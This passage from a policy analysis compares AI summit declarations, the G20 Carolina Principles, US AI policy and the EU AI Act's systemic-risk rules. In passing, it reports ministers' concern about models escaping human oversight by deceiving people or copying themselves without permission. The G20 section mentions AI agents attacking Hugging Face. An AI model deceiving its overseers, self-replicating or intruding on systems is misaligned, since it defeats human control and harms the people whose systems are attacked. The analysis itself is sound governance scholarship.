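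The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific. They recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

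India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda supported the ministers' statement. China joined neither text, and Brazil and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley Park, did not join the ministers' statement. Most of the 27 countries took on little work by joining. Their ministers accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but few of the countries had anyone developing such models.

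### The Paris declaration and the two refusals

France held the third summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-chair. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, contrasts it with Bletchley Park, where the hosts limited attendance to 100 people from 30 countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

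The joint statement set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its supporters launched a platform for AI in the public interest and welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use. In one short paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". In diplomatic drafting, noting a commitment is weaker than endorsing it. The statement did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that the ministers had planned in Seoul.

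Sources differ on how many signed the Paris declaration. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries, while CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. The official list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), issued on the summit's last day, has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency had said more countries might still sign, which may explain the higher count.

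China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all attended the Bletchley Park summit, are also missing from the list of signatories.

Britain did not sign the declaration. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government had agreed with much of it but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. On the day of the declaration, the prime minister's office had said that it did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

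The gap on security was partly deliberate. A footnote in the Élysée's version limits the declaration to civilian uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. Britain had accepted that limit when it hosted the Bletchley summit, where participants still addressed cyberattacks and biotechnology. The British complaint makes most sense as an objection to dropping those subjects.

The Law Gazette reported that the American government had declined to explain its refusal, and that the United States and Britain had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". CSIS understood that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If both accounts are accurate, neither adding the security content that Britain wanted nor removing the passages that the United States disliked would by itself have satisfied both countries.

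### Vance's speech

The best public evidence of American thinking is the vice president's speech at the summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that the administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the first choice of foreign partners, oppose excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and make sure workers gained from it. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

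Vance expected a new industrial revolution comparable to the steam engine or Bessemer steel, but he also promised that AI would "never replace human beings". His economic forecast is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, a category that includes electricity, than to Amodei's prediction of millions of tireless geniuses. His insistence on keeping the American lead belongs to the prize view, so a government can evidently hold both views at once.

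He attributed the dangers he saw to people and institutions, never to the technology itself. He warned that regulators might strangle the industry and that large companies might use AI to censor their users, and he said authoritarian regimes had already stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance. He promised to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". A government that thinks this way would see export controls as a way to address the danger and protect the American lead in AI, whereas a rule restraining American developers would put that lead at risk and remove almost none of the danger.

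Vance also argued that the loudest demands for safety rules often come from dominant companies that would benefit if regulation kept out competitors. This argument applies to executives such as Amodei, but much less to researchers with no product to protect, and over a hundred contributors to the first International AI Safety Report had published their findings on AI's capabilities and risks a week before the summit.

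The speech also appealed to American commercial interests. Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028 and said that more than half would probably go to the United States. He complained about what European laws on digital services and data protection cost American firms, and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. An administration that feared AI more might still have objected to those laws, so it is unclear from the speech how much of the American position rests on beliefs about the technology.

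Vance said that the world needed regulatory regimes that would foster AI "rather than strangle" it. He therefore did not reject international rules altogether, which left some room for a different kind of declaration.

### New Delhi

India called its summit the "AI Impact Summit" and organized it around people, planet and progress. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), earlier meetings had emphasized frontier risks and voluntary safety commitments, and India "widened the lens" to include economic growth and social inclusion. The joint text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency.

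The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. In the nearest equivalent passage, the participants called it important to understand "the potential security aspects" of AI and recognized the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". They supported a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country can adapt, but described it as voluntary and non-binding. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about three pages. The participants only "take note" of most of the summit's own initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI.

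Almost everyone could join on these terms. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91, the figure in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran, Israel, China, Britain and the United States.

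The American endorsement looks odd given what Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the same summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). He also recalled with approval Vance's attempt to move the conversation from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

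The Paris statement called for coordination in "international governance" and mentioned gender equality, linguistic diversity, market concentration and two planned UN bodies on AI. The New Delhi declaration omits all of this and never uses the word "governance". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures, and the differences between the two texts fit that reading well.

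Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. The New Delhi text is less clear about global governance than the Paris statement and covers national security hardly any better, so both of Britain's official objections to the Paris statement in 2025 apply to it at least as strongly. Perhaps the British government had come to expect less of summit declarations. Refusing may also have been easier in 2025 because the United States refused too, though British officials said their reasons were their own.

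### The four texts compared

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul (ministers), 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 (later 29) | 27 | 58 | 87 (later 89) |
| African countries | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Absent among the US, UK, China and India | none | China | US and UK | none |
| Severe risks named | "catastrophic" harm, with concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control | chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | none | none |
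| Uses of the word "risk" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Binding duties | none | none | none | none |

Word counts are a crude measure, but the space each text gives to safety shows the same pattern. The Bletchley Declaration opens with two paragraphs on AI's uses and benefits, and most of the other eight concern risk and how to address it. The Seoul Ministerial Statement has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Only one of the six priorities set in Paris concerns safety, and it also covers openness, ethics and several other qualities. Of the seven themes in New Delhi, one concerns security and the other six concern growth, access and efficient use.

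Access to AI was on the agenda from the start. At Bletchley Park, participants welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the "digital divide", the gap between people who can use digital technology and people who cannot. Access was then one sentence in a text about danger, but it later became the main subject.

### Countries that use AI built elsewhere

The New Delhi participants wrote that affordable access to AI resources would be "critical to enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". In this view, AI is chiefly a tool for development, useful in clinics, schools, farming and public services, and the main risk is being left without it. A declaration backed by 89 countries is weak evidence of what any one of them wants, and India, which has a large technology industry, has ambitions that most of the others do not share. Still, the position makes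 sense for any government whose citizens mostly use models from American or Chinese companies.

Such a government has little reason to spend diplomatic effort on frontier models, even if it believes the warnings. Suppose it agrees with State A, the state in the earlier example that saw AI as a danger. It puts the chance of severe harm at 5 percent and the loss at 1,000. The proposed rule removes a fifth of that risk, but nearly all of the reduction comes from the countries where the developers are. If one more signature raised the share from 20 percent to 20.1 percent, it would be worth 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.05 to the government that gave it, against a compliance cost of 2. The government would do better to stay out and let the others act. (These figures are as invented as the earlier ones.)

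A strict rule might also harm these countries in ways beyond the cost of compliance. Limits on open-weight models, or licenses that only a few companies could obtain, would make them more dependent on foreign suppliers and might raise the prices they pay. The few officials who would have to negotiate on frontier safety often also negotiate on trade, telecommunications and aid.

The American offer in New Delhi suited this outlook. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) promised allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies", which in practice means systems built on American chips, cloud services and models. "Every country will want to chart their own AI destiny," Kratsios said in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. A government that wants AI as a prize can therefore agree quite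 easily with one that wants it for development, since the first is selling what the second hopes to buy. They may yet disagree about how much the buyer should depend on the seller. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that India had been the most confident of any country in rejecting the idea that AI is a race between the United States and China.

Critics may call this view complacent. A government that holds it can answer that it bases its priorities on what it controls: it can train nurses to use a diagnostic tool next year, but it cannot change how a laboratory in California tests a model. It can also argue that delay harms people who lack a doctor or a teacher now, while the catastrophe is still a forecast. Its best argument may be that countries need capacity before they can work on safety. A country without engineers, computing power or people who can test software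 cannot check a foreign model or respond when one fails, so access and training would make it a more useful partner in any later safety regime.

The argument about capacity is good, but it would justify a more substantial declaration than the New Delhi text. The text's supporters could have promised to train safety testers or to report incidents to one another, but they did neither. The argument about control also leaves out countries' exposure to harm. An engineered disease or a large cyberattack would reach countries that had no part in building the model behind it, and those with weak hospitals and small security agencies would probably cope worst.

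These governments might also have more influence together than separately. If dozens of countries made the same safety test a condition of public purchasing, developers would find their combined market hard to ignore. The countries would not need a treaty or any view about superintelligence to do this, and it would fit the access agenda, since a ministry that buys AI for hospitals needs to know whether it works.

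### What became of the Seoul commitments

Companies made the best-known promises in Seoul. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, leading developers voluntarily agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. CSIS reported that many had done so by the Paris summit, although none presented its framework there and the companies used the stage to show new products. The pledge therefore had some effect despite having no legal force. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, which helps explain why Nagar still called enforcement shaky in May 2026.

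Governments did worse on their own commitments. The final scientific report that ministers expected before the Paris summit appeared on time. Their plan for thresholds had the same deadline, but the Paris declaration contains no proposals or new date, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention thresholds. Publishing a report commits no government to a position, but setting a threshold would have required governments to agree in advance on how dangerous a model must be before action is required, which is the question on which their assessments differ most.

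Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. The British institute continued to test frontier models under its new name.

The summit declarations have become less clear about the future of the series. In 2023 the participants agreed to meet again the following year, and the leaders in Seoul named France as the next host. The Paris statement listed several coming events, including a summit in Kigali, but not the one in India. The New Delhi text mentions only "continued cooperation", with no host, date or unfinished task for a later summit. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the series to end, to concentrate on existing bodies such as those of the UN.

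### Whether wider participation cost the question of severe risk

The number of countries endorsing the summit declaration roughly tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, and severe risk disappeared from the text over the same period. The Bletchley list was short mainly because Britain had invited few countries, and there is no sign that the others would have refused to sign. New Zealand, which had not been at the summit, later joined the declaration. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the hosts gave up language on severe risk to gain more signatories.

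As far as the texts show, lower-income countries did not demand the omission either. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda had accepted a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and a detailed account of weapons and loss of control in 2024. They could presumably have done so again, since the words required nothing of them. Some of the newcomers might have objected, but a general warning would probably not have kept a country away from a summit that offered it skills and technology.

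The United States was the government most likely to have refused such a text in 2026. In Paris, Vance had dismissed talk of safety, and Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi. Leaving out severe risk was not enough to win American support, because the Paris drafters had left it out and the United States still refused. But leaving it out may still have been necessary, along with removing international governance. If there was a trade, its purpose was probably to keep the country with the most frontier developers, not to attract the dozens of poorer countries that joined.

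A simpler explanation is that the hosts had other priorities. France wanted investment and India wanted development, and a summit with more than a hundred delegations and many subjects has little time for each subject. Severe risk can drop off such an agenda even if no one objects to discussing it. In Paris, the leaders talked about growth, and severe risk moved to the side events, where researchers discussed loss of control.

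The earlier warnings were not binding, so their removal changed no government's obligations. The abandoned plan for thresholds is a more serious loss, since later rules could have used them to decide when a model needed restrictions. Reviving that plan would require only the few countries where companies build frontier models, rather than all 89, but China, one of those few, had not joined it even in 2024.

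## The United States at the G20: high expectations of AI and a case for few rules

In New Delhi the United States endorsed a text that another government had drafted, but as president of the G20 in 2026 it could set its own agenda. The G20 is made up of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and accounts for most of the world's output. On September 1 and 2, Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hosted a meeting of technology and trade ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

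A White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new organizations to oversee AI, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. Kratsios also asked members to adopt the "Carolina Principles", a set of guidelines for emerging technologies. In *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the request about organizations concerned who could write rules, whatever those rules said. A government without an AI regulator would find it harder to adopt strict rules later, even if it came to see AI as more dangerous.

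### What the ministers agreed

The final text, the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), has 24 aims covering a technology's path from research through testing to widespread use. Most concern research funding, public purchasing, training and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which a company is exempt from some rules), and a few concern regulation. The ministers aimed to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" and to limit new regulation to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They also agreed to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", meaning the benefits people miss when a technology is adopted late or not at all.

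The Principles omit the American request about new organizations. They do not discourage a government from founding an AI regulator, and a government that finds a gap in its laws may write new rules to fill it. The ministers never mentioned AI by name. They introduced each group of aims with "We aim to" and set no deadlines or requirement to report progress.

In a longer joint statement, the G20 ministers called AI "a transformative technology that can lead the world to an abundant future". They planned to try it in public services and affirmed that consumers would choose the best models through competition. They repeatedly called for "secure and trustworthy" AI and spoke of protecting people from risks, but did not say which risks. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (G20, 2026), a companion text on jobs, describes AI as a tool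 that could help workers "thrive and lead".

News outlets described the result differently. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reported a call to avoid rules that would hinder innovation, while MeriTalk reported support for "flexible, risk-based regulation". Both accounts have a basis in the joint statement, in which ministers warned against inflexible regulation but also accepted "risk-based approaches".

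Lutnick called the outcome "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). He told reporters that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Neither main text lists supporters.

### How China and the EU could agree

China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, set out a position at the meeting almost opposite to the American one. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reported that Jiang wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting AI standards and cited President Xi Jinping's call for a global governance framework with broad support. China still joined the consensus on the innovation statement. That same week, it accepted only part of a statement by the G20's finance ministers, objecting to language on trade imbalances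 and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Since China was willing to object, its support for the innovation statement suggests that it saw little in the text that would harm its interests.

The EU did not have to change anything either, because the Principles favor existing law and the AI Act was already law by September 2026. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reported that the Trump administration used the meeting to draw a "bright line" between American and European regulation. But on the day the meeting opened, the European Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

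The table sets out how each side could interpret the main clauses. The interpretations are inferred from the governments' stated policies.

| Clause | American reading | Chinese or European reading |
|---|---|---|
| Apply existing law where appropriate | AI needs no law of its own | The EU's AI Act is existing law |
| Limit new rules to novel gaps | There are few gaps | Frontier models create several |
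| Preserve national sovereignty | No global authority over AI | No American pressure on domestic law |
| Allow engagement in international discussions | Talks without new institutions | The UN can work toward shared rules |

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Axios that the differences between European and US regulation were "not so big" in practice. She said Europe regulates in advance, while protections in the United States often come through court cases, and she also cited hundreds of state rules. Stan tested her claim against an August settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The settlement supports her claim for common, limited harms, because courts can correct a company after some people have suffered. It is much weaker evidence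 for frontier models, because a court can't usefully act after a catastrophe.

Canada came to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". The Principles refer to building public trust but do not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, at a meeting in Brazil, the G20's digital economy ministers had reaffirmed the importance of "safety, resilience, security and trust" (G20, 2024).

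The G20's earlier record on AI suggests that the Principles will not constrain anyone much. Researchers at the University of Toronto gave full marks to all 20 members they assessed, including the United States, China and the EU, for complying with an AI commitment in the 2023 leaders' declaration. If governments with such different policies can all comply fully, the commitment has probably done little to align them. Stan argues that G20 language matters anyway, because national governments cite it when they act at home. Officials can now use the Principles to argue against a new AI law, by quoting the opportunity cost of delay, or for one, by quoting the clause on gaps.

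The ministers' work feeds into the leaders' summit, which Trump is due to host at his Doral resort in Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*. The leaders could repeat the compromise from Chapel Hill, or the United States could again seek the promise about new organizations.

### From the 2023 order to the action plan

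President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. The order treated the most capable models as a potential danger and required companies training the largest ones to notify the federal government and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it at the start of his second term in January 2025, a few weeks before the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration.

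Trump's alternative, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025. According to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?*, its aim was to "achieve global dominance" by supporting private companies, building infrastructure and persuading other countries to use American AI. The administration proposed to remove rules that held back the industry and to deny AI-related federal funding to states with "burdensome" AI regulations. It also accused China of interfering in codes of conduct proposed by bodies such as the UN, and called for stronger export controls. The plan still assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks.

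Kratsios extended this policy to international rules, telling the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. He said much the same in New Delhi. In Chapel Hill he was more diplomatic, presenting the Carolina Principles as guidelines that could work "within any legal system".

The administration regards AI as a major technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes energy shortages as bottlenecks to "AI supremacy". The day before the Chapel Hill meeting, Trump said that people who opposed data centers would end up "backwards and poor" and were helping China.

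Biden's officials also expected a great deal of AI, and they too restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The two administrations seem to have disagreed less about AI's importance than about its dangers. Biden's order addressed the harm a model might do, while Trump's policy mainly addresses the risk that a rival will build better models.

Some of the administration's actions fit this account less well. In the summer of 2025 it allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chips to China, even as the action plan called for closing loopholes in export controls. A government convinced that the race would decide the balance of power would probably have given up those sales. The administration may have hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but that would mean it counts market share as a large part of winning.

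### The case for few rules

The more a government expects from AI, the more it expects to lose from delay. If a rule holds AI back by a year, a country loses roughly a year of whatever AI would have added to its income. A government that expects AI to add 1 percent might accept that loss for a modest reduction in risk. If it expects 10 percent, the rule has to prevent ten times as much expected harm to justify the same delay. In the signing condition from the earlier example, greater expectations raise both the cost of compliance, c, and the value of leading, V. Some of the loss falls on patients who wait for a treatment or workers who would have earned more, and regulators may overlook them because nobody can say exactly who they are. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), an industry group that campaigns for strong patents, made this point to Lutnick and Kratsios after the meeting,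 praising ministers for recognizing "the very real costs of delaying or foregoing innovation" (C4IP, 2026).

Rivalry with China gives the United States another reason to want few rules. Chinese open-weight models are gaining ground on American ones, and a country that builds its public services on Chinese models may be slow to switch back. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, told Reuters that this had increased the administration's urgency to keep the world "within the American tech ecosystem". International rules could hurt that effort by slowing American developers while Chinese ones evaded the rules. Different rules in each market would also make American products more expensive to sell abroad.

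The American distrust of international bodies is fairly easy to explain. Most of the largest AI companies are American, so much of a global regulator's work would be regulating American companies, and China would have a say in it. The regulator would also be difficult to close. A legislature that misjudges a new technology can amend its own law, but changing an international organization's mandate usually requires the agreement of governments that have come to benefit from it. These concerns would be reasonable even for a government that took the danger from AI seriously.

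The most interesting of Kratsios's four arguments concerns existing law. He told the ministers that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy ...". A hospital that harms a patient by relying on faulty software is already answerable under medical and liability law, and a health regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI agency would. He accepted that some technologies need new rules, and gave the example of drone delivery, because the authorities had written aviation rules without large fleets of small drones in mind.

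### What the case leaves out

Kratsios treats AI as an ordinary technology, but the administration treats it as almost unique when it argues about growth and China. These positions can be reconciled if AI's benefits are extraordinary and its risks are ordinary. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument, since a more powerful technology can probably also do more harm. If so, L, the loss in the signing condition, would rise along with c and V, and high expectations alone would not settle whether to regulate.

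The drone example also supports the case for new rules, because it shows that Kratsios accepts them where a technology does something the old ones did not anticipate. The disagreement is then about what counts as "novel". OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only weeks before the meeting, and computer crime laws generally assume a person who intended the intrusion. A government that sees AI as a danger could cite the attack as evidence of the kind of gap the Principles describe, while one that considers the attack an ordinary security failure would point to OpenAI's liability for damage.

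Some risks are also hard for a country to manage alone. The same week, according to Stan, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) reported that those ministers, meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, backed AI investment and called for stronger measures against financial crime. Finance ministers deal with bank failures that can spread across borders within days, which may explain why they were more willing to discuss safeguards than the ministers in Chapel Hill. The warning also complicates the American case against international bodies, since one of those bodies issued it.

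Just Security calls the claim that regulation slows innovation unfounded, citing Uber, which gained legitimacy by adapting to local rules. One company is weak evidence, and Uber's history could support either side. The objection is stronger when based on the Principles themselves, in which ministers treat public trust as a condition of adoption. Some rules could speed up the use of AI if they make hospitals and banks more willing to buy it.

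Critics also note that the American position suits American companies. Reuters reported that it largely matched the views of the biggest AI firms, which want less regulation around the world or a chance to shape the rules. It also reported that federal requirements could hurt these firms' profits by slowing releases. The guest list in Chapel Hill did little to counter the criticism, since ministers were due to hear from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

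The match does not prove that the companies' interests caused the policy, because an administration that sincerely believed in the race with China would also want its companies to grow. The industry is also divided. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organization to test the most powerful systems before release, modeled on the private body that polices stockbrokers under federal oversight. Amodei had asked for binding tests a month earlier. The administration was more permissive on testing than some of the companies it is accused of serving. Commercial interests explain its trade policy better than its opposition to safety testing, because almost every American AI company benefits from open foreign markets.

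### The dispute inside the United States

The president's policy lacks settled support at home. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Many Republican senators who support American leadership in AI voted to remove it, although the White House regards state rules as an obstacle to that leadership. Opponents of the provision had argued that it would endanger children online, K-12 Dive reported. In December 2025 Trump used his executive power to order the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

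In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill, described in Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Like the White House, Sanders and Casar expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful, but they want to stop the development that Trump wants to accelerate.

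Also in September, the White House took a much lighter approach by relying on the companies' voluntary commitment. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted this with the fines the same firms face in Europe. Anthropic, one of the signatories, was meanwhile circulating a draft federal law in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no license under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The law would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state law.

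The draft would still let the federal government stop a release, which the voluntary commitment does not. Until Congress passes a law, American policy on frontier models depends largely on the president and may not last long (Biden's order lasted less than 15 months). This limits what other governments can expect from an agreement with Washington.

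## The European Union's AI Act: one law containing two assessments

Unlike the United States, the European Union has put its AI policy into a statute, which can be amended only if the European Parliament and the member governments agree. The AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024. It applies to any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever it is based, including the American and Chinese developers whose models many Europeans use.

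Most of the Act regulates AI as a product, with duties that depend on what people use it for. Legislators later added a chapter that regulates the most capable general-purpose models themselves, because they thought these models might pose "systemic risk" whatever their intended use.

### A product law, and an addition to it

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. A government that saw AI as an ordinary technology could have written the Act's original provisions. They borrow their approach from EU rules on toys, elevators and medical devices, which require manufacturers to assess a product's risks before selling it. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as some ways of scoring people on their social behavior. It classes others as "high-risk", including software that screens job applicants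 or decides who gets a loan. Developers of high-risk systems must check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make it possible for a person to oversee the system. Developers of a program that recommends films have almost no duties under the Act.

The approach is harder to apply to a model with no particular use. The developer of a large language model can't know whether a customer will turn it into a tutor, a hiring tool or a hacking assistant. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore proposed separate duties for such models, which it called foundation models.

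At the start of November 2023, France and Germany endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, with its warning of catastrophic harm. Later that month they joined Italy in a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. The three countries argued that the risks lie in the models' applications, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France was home to Mistral AI and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two of the few European companies building large language models. Chatham House reports that the French and German governments cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the requirements.

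The French and German governments could take both positions without changing their minds about the danger. The declaration had required nothing of its signatories, whereas the new chapter would impose duties on companies that the two governments hoped would compete with OpenAI.

In December 2023 the negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. Commission officials thought that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were then above the threshold, so the compromise spared European developers the heavier duties. Governments could have wanted this result to protect their own companies, or because they believed that only the most capable models could be dangerous, and we cannot tell from the outcome which reason mattered more.

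### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition of systemic risk. It is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with "a significant impact on the Union market" because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission gives loss of control over a model as one example. The reference to the market shows that this chapter, too, is part of a law about products.

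A model can enter the class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as amended in July 2026. First, it can have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Second, the Commission can designate it as equivalent, using criteria such as its number of users or its access to tools.

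For many large language models, developers can estimate the computing used in training with a formula from the guidelines:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the threshold, so the model falls in the class unless Meta can show that it does not belong there. The version with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

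A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may be slightly over the threshold.

The developer can contest the classification by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores. The model's safeguards are not grounds for contesting the classification because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and the developer has to keep managing it.

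Computing power is a rough measure of danger. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, it does not have to count the computing power used to train the large one. A small but very capable model can therefore stay under the threshold unless the Commission designates it.

The standard also moves, because the Commission compares each model with the best models of the day rather than a fixed level of ability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after better models overtook it, but its developer would have a stronger case for removing it from the class. The thresholds for dangerous abilities that ministers planned in Seoul would have avoided this problem. The EU's computing threshold was still 10²⁵ operations after the 2026 amendments, although developers now use far more computing than when negotiators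 chose it.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, though the Act exempts some open-source models. For models in the systemic-risk class, Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a copy of the legal text, lists further duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

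The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Independent experts drafted the code, and its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the systemic-risk class and names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

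For each of these risks, the developer defines the level it considers acceptable and explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Governments therefore did not have to agree on how dangerous a model may be, the question that had stopped the Seoul ministers, because each company proposes its own answer and the AI Office decides whether to object.

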